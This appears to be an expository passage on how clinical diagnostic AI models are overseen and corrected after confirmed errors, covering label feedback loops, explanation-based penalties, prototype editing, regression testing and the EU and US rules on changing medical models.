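Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't require a second reader for a diagnosis. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

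US law exempts some decision-support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so displaying its reasons doesn't exempt a model that classifies tumours from slides.

Amoei and colleagues complain that guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where it should take place or how to tell whether it works. A doctor's right to override the model, for example, protects the patient only if the doctor uses it in the right cases. If the expert in the two-type example overrode the model in every dispute, the team would diagnose 90% of patients correctly, fewer than the model would alone.

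## Changing the model after an error is confirmed

If a molecular test shows that the disputed tumour is type 3, the hospital corrects the patient's record, but the model would still classify the same slide as type 1. Its developers can use the error to change the model in several ways, from storing one case to retraining the whole network.

### What counts as a confirmed error

An override shows that a doctor disagreed with the model, but the doctor's diagnosis may be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the doctors rejected 12 of the model's wrong answers and 8 of its right ones. If the hospital retrained the model on these 20 overrides, at least 40% of the new labels would be wrong. Retraining on all 100 final diagnoses would not solve the problem. At least 16 of those labels would be wrong, including 8 that repeat model errors the doctors accepted.

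*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) is more optimistic and calls expert clinicians' overrides the most valuable data a clinical system produces. It sorts them into context, judgment, workflow, protocol and capability overrides, each requiring a different update. In the tumour case, a doctor might reject "type 1" because of something in the patient's history that the model never received. Retraining the model on the slide alone would then teach it little.

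The framework starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a clinician prefers option a to option b is

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where r is the value of an option. It then lets this probability depend on the patient, the payment contract and the clinician's capability as well. Otherwise, a system could learn to stop making correct but difficult recommendations because clinicians keep rejecting them, which the paper calls suppression bias. This is a proposal for care recommendations in general. For a tumour type, a molecular test is a simpler way to find out whether the override was right.

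It also helps to record what the error was, because a developer can do much more with "the model mistook an ECG lead for disease" than with a bare rejection. In the interviews in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists wanted to mark where an error was and add a short comment. They cared most about recurring false alarms, such as those caused by nipple shadows or ECG leads.

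Developers sometimes train a language model on scores that another AI model gives its answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reviews several clinical models trained this way. None of the studies prospectively compared the AI judge's labels with clinicians' labels using clinical measures independent of that judge. The paper proposes training two otherwise identical models, one on the AI judge's labels and one on clinicians' labels, and deciding in advance how much worse the first may perform.

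### When the model influences its own training data

Even an undisputed diagnosis can be a bad label if the doctor took it from the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated how such errors build up. Their model used 31,000 intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours, and they updated it every year with that year's data. The simulation turned false alarms into recorded deaths, as if doctors had stopped treatment because of them:

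recorded outcome = 1 if the patient would have died anyway, or if the model raised a false alarm and z = 1

Here z equals 1 with probability p. In most of the experiments, p was 1, so every false alarm corrupted a label. With each update, the model learned more of its own earlier mistakes. Its accuracy could still look stable, because the developers would measure it against the corrupted labels.

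One comparison in the simulation supports confirming labels. A model with a 20% false positive rate, with half of its errors kept out of the records, deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors were all recorded. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels in the records. The first model's errors were removed at random, whereas the second model's stricter threshold had removed only borderline errors. Adam and colleagues conclude that correcting labels afterwards can work better than making the model more cautious.

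A model that classifies tumours is easier to correct than a prognostic model, because treatment doesn't change which type a tumour was, and a laboratory can often test stored tissue later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. Doctors withhold a form of life support because the chance is below 10%, the patient dies, and the next version of the model learns from this death. A successful warning can also distort the data, because it looks like a false alarm once doctors have prevented the predicted outcome. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining may remove useful signals for this reason. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests leaving out outcomes that the model may have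 influenced.

Labels can also go missing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when it is confident of the result. If doctors always comply, nobody learns the true result in those cases. A hospital that skipped molecular tests for confident "type 1" answers would miss the model's confident errors. It could instead test a random 10% of these tumours and count each result ten times when estimating accuracy.

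### Storing the case and adding counterexamples

The most local change is to store the confirmed case. A nearest-neighbour model can use it immediately. Suppose the model gives the most common diagnosis among the five most similar stored cases, and for the next such slide these were three type 1 tumours and two type 3. If the new case, a type 3 tumour, replaces one of the type 1 tumours, the diagnosis changes to type 3. A concept bottleneck model can store a corrected finding and reuse it for similar patients, as described earlier. Either model will apply the correction to the wrong patients if it matches slides by their stain.

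A neural network needs further training to correct an error, but adding one slide labelled "type 3" gives it no information about why it was wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed adding counterexamples too. Their method, CAIPI, shows a user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. CAIPI then creates counterexamples by copying the case and changing the marked part while keeping the label.

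If a slide has a pen mark, its copies might have ink of another colour, or ordinary tissue where the ink was. Suppose a linear model calculates its score as w₁ × nuclei + w₂ × ink. Two copies that differ only in the ink can have the same score only if w₂ is zero, so training on them pushes w₂ towards zero.

In CAIPI, the user marks irrelevant parts only when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, as in the tumour dispute, the user only gives the correct label. A developer could also make counterexamples for wrong predictions, as long as each one has the confirmed label.

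*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) tested counterexamples on small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a grey patch whose shade indicated the category in the training images but was random in the test images. The last row of the table shows a different method, which penalises the model for relying on the patch.

| Correction | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
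|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
| Three per image | 92% | 85% |
| Five per image | 92% | 85% |
| Penalty for relying on the patch | 89% | 85% |

One counterexample per image produced most of the gain. However, a program simulated the user and marked the patch perfectly in every training image. These conditions are very different from those in a hospital with one corrected slide.

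### Penalising reliance on a marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the images unchanged and add a penalty to the training objective. An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and training minimises

L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log p(k | xₙ)]²

The first part is the usual prediction error over the training images xₙ with their true types yₙ. In the second part, Aₙd is 1 if the expert marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities of the types k change when that pixel changes slightly. Squaring it penalises both increases and decreases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also includes a standard penalty on large network weights.

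Consider one update for a slide with a pen mark. A very simple model uses a tissue pattern x₁ and ink x₂, and calculates

log-odds of type 1 over type 3 = −x₁ + 3x₂

Both are present (x₁ = x₂ = 1), so the log-odds are 2 and the model gives type 1 a probability of 88%. The molecular test shows type 3, and the pathologist marks the ink as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic short, this example penalises the gradient of the log-odds, which for ink is its weight of 3. The prediction error is 2.13. With λ = 0.25, the penalty is 0.25 × 3², or 2.25. The table shows the effect of one training step with a learning rate of 0.1.

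| | Tissue weight | Ink weight | Probability of type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −1.00 | 3.00 | 88% |
| Correct label only | −1.09 | 2.91 | 86% |
| Correct label and penalty | −1.09 | 2.76 | 84% |

Training on the label alone changes both weights by the same amount, because the slide contains both the tissue pattern and the ink. The penalty lowers only the ink weight. If further steps reduced the ink weight to zero and left the tissue weight at −1.09, the probability of type 1 would fall to 25%.

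Marking one slide has little effect in a real training set, because training on other slides raises the ink weight again as long as ink predicts type 1 in them. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, before the network switched to another rule. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

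The penalty worked well on handwritten digits with grey squares in the corners. The squares' shade predicted the digit in the training images but not in the test images, and an ordinary network was right in 55% of test cases, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the network's normal accuracy. The researchers could mark the squares exactly because they had added them.

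Developers normally pick the λ that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, but those images may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If λ is far too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance.

They also suggest a method to use when nobody can say which evidence is irrelevant. After training one model, the program marks the pixels that most influenced that model and trains another to avoid them. An expert then chooses between models that are similarly accurate but use different evidence. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the squares, although a later one used them again.

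Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of the penalty to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. The leaf samples lay on a nutrient gel called agar, and the network recognised many diseased samples by the agar instead of the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and the researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over healthy and diseased leaves, for images that recorded many wavelengths of light.

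| Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction seems to have made the network worse on the original test images. Those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a network that stops using it loses an advantage. The uncorrected network did no better than chance in one test where the background was replaced. A developer who looked only at the first row would have rejected a useful correction.

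The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They point out that these photographs lack many of the wavelengths at which the disease is easiest to see.

In the leaf experiment, an expert supplied the rule but nobody corrected individual explanations, and the clothing and digit experiments simulated all the feedback. Medical researchers have built systems that collect feedback from doctors. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) uses this feedback to train the network further, and *MEDebiaser* (2025) lets physicians correct the model's explanations before its training resumes. Doctors' marks will be less exact than simulated ones, which is one reason Ross and colleagues discourage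 the model from using marked pixels rather than forbid it.

### Editing prototypes

A prototype network compares a slide with stored training patches, called prototypes. An expert may be able to see that a prototype shows ink and ask for its removal. Deleting it without retraining can damage the model, because training tuned the other prototypes' weights with it in place. Retraining takes time and may restore the prototype's influence.

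Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by calculating a large set of nearly equally good models in advance. They keep the network and its prototypes fixed and vary only the weights w that connect prototypes to diagnoses. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. All weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the program looks for weights inside the ellipsoid that give this prototype a weight of zero. If there are none, it warns the user that the removal would cost too much accuracy.

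Suppose two type 1 prototypes have weights of 2 and 1, and H has 0.02 on its diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere. Deleting the first prototype raises the loss by 0.04. If the second weight can also change, its best new value is 1 + (0.01 / 0.02) × 2 = 2, and the loss rises by only 0.03. The second prototype now counts twice as much, so the expert should look at it again. In a real example from the paper, removing one prototype also roughly doubled the weight of another, rather different prototype.

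In a user study, 31 lay people corrected a bird classifier. The researchers had added a coloured square to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, and the participants removed every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, they removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The table compares ways to remove such prototypes.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
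| Deleting the prototypes | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Deleting them and retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Choosing from the precomputed models | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

The new method was fast and preserved the classifier's accuracy but did not improve it. ProtoPDebug's small average gain is unreliable because its results varied by about ten points between users.

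Donnelly and colleagues also edited a model that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes lay outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The researchers were not dermatologists, so this doesn't show how well clinicians would edit such a model.

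The warning can be misleading because it is based on how removing a prototype affects accuracy on the training data, where a shortcut is useful by definition. If most type 1 slides have ink on them, removing the ink prototype will reduce that accuracy, and the program may warn against a removal that should be made. A warning about a clearly irrelevant prototype could mean that the model depends heavily on a shortcut and needs different training data.

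### Removing a shortcut from the features or the data

A developer can also try to remove a shortcut from the features that a network calculates for each slide. Subtracting the average features of slides without ink from those of slides with ink gives a direction v that represents ink. If v has length 1, the corrected features are

z′ = z − (z · v) v

The rest of the network then receives z′ instead of z. This correction is quick and affects all future slides. But if most inked slides show type 1 tumours, v will also contain part of the difference between type 1 and type 3, and removing v will discard medical information. The developer should therefore compare slides of the same tumour type, or the same slides before and after cleaning. The network may also represent ink in more than one direction. In the comparison of 20 pathology models mentioned earlier, correcting the features was not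 enough.

Changing the training data can address the cause of an error. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits chest radiographs by combining two existing image-generating models. It is meant to address a less obvious shortcut, in which a model recognises one disease by the signs of another that often accompanies it. A developer can add the signs of one disease to a radiograph and check whether the prediction for the other changes. If it does, training on such edited images with the right labels makes the model rely less on this shortcut. As with generated counterfactuals, the tool may change more of the image than the developer intended.

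The broadest option is to retrain the model on a larger collection of confirmed cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists label new scans and correct the outlines of findings. The model retrains on these selected cases almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without human supervision.

### How a correction can fail

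A network can lose earlier abilities when it learns from new cases, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) lists it among the risks of medical systems that continue to learn in use. The network uses the same weights for all tumour types. If developers train it further on only 50 corrected type 3 slides, it can reduce its error by favouring type 3 everywhere, because the new training data contains no type 1 slides for it to get wrong. Mixing the new slides with a large sample of old ones makes forgetting less likely. The orthopaedic guide also mentions low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

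A correction can also introduce errors for other patients. Suppose the old model was wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, and the update corrects 50 of these errors but adds 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but the model is now wrong about 30 patients it would have got right before. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises developers for judging updates by overall performance alone, which hides such new errors. Doctors who have learned to trust the model in those cases may be slow to notice the errors. According to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank Based Compatibility* (2023), an updated model that behaves differently from what its users expect can make the team of users and model perform worse.

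Experts may also correct the model in opposite directions. In the chest radiograph study described earlier, human readers disagreed with each other about 32% of the time. If the model changed after every correction, its answer for a borderline tumour could depend on who had used it last. Developers can wait to change the model until several experts or a test have confirmed the same error. They might also give more weight to better experts, but *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against inferring competence from the speed or style of someone's corrections. Difficult cases, tiredness and an unfamiliar program also affect speed and style.

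A change to the model can also correct the explanation but not the prediction. Suppose a network adds 3 to the type 1 score whenever it detects ink, however dark the ink is. Making the ink slightly darker or lighter then changes nothing, so the gradient in the marked region and the penalty of Ross and colleagues are both zero. The heatmap would show no reliance on ink, although the ink still decides the diagnosis. To detect this, the developer has to remove the ink and run the model again, as Schramowski and colleagues did when they replaced the background of the leaves.

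### Testing the new version

Before releasing an update, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare them case by case.

| Cases | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| The corrected slide | The update did not fix the original error |
| Its neighbours: the same slide without ink, and similar tumours of both types | The model memorised one slide, or now calls similar type 1 tumours type 3 |
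| A fixed set of confirmed cases that the developer never uses for training (a regression set) | The model lost earlier abilities |
| Subgroups by tumour type, laboratory, scanner and age | The average hides harm to some patients |

Retesting the model on the corrected slide is the weakest of these tests, because a network can memorise a slide it has trained on. Testing it on the neighbours shows whether the correction carries over to new patients. Some neighbours should come from other laboratories, and all should have a confirmed diagnosis.

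When a subgroup has few cases, testing can only reveal large problems in it. If the new version makes no new errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate of new errors is probably below 0.3% (with 95% confidence). If the set includes only 40 type 3 tumours, finding no new errors among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 7% for that type. For a rare tumour type, the developer may have to collect cases from several hospitals before deciding.

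Hospitals often test a new version silently, without showing doctors its answers. This can reveal ordinary errors on current patients, but Adam and colleagues note that it can't detect the feedback they simulated, which begins only when the model's answers influence decisions. The hospital therefore has to keep testing a random sample of cases after release.

It should also be able to return to the old version. For models that adapt during use, *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* recommends that a separate monitor decide when to accept or undo an update. The monitor's own settings should stay fixed, and it should not learn from the correction that prompted the update. The paper also recommends that developers report how often they undo updates. If they never undo one, either every update was good or the monitor doesn't work.

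### Rules on changing a medical model

*Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) describes a way to use a radiologist's feedback on one image without retraining the model. It claims this is an advantage partly because products in clinical use are not allowed to train on user feedback. That claim is too broad, because American and European law both allow a manufacturer to plan such changes in advance.

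In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, provides an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

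FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The methods should cover the data, the retraining, the performance criteria and how updates reach users. For the tumour model, a plan might allow retraining on new slides with a molecular diagnosis, provided that accuracy does not fall for any tumour type. If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes the plan doesn't cover go through the usual process.

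Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" (Article 43). Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem close to the one Adam and colleagues simulated. The amendment described in the previous section has postponed these duties, but the EU's separate rules for medical devices already cover changes to a certified device.

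Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a purchased high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Retraining the model on the hospital's own slides to correct it might have this effect, but adding a confirmed case to a collection for the manufacturer does not.
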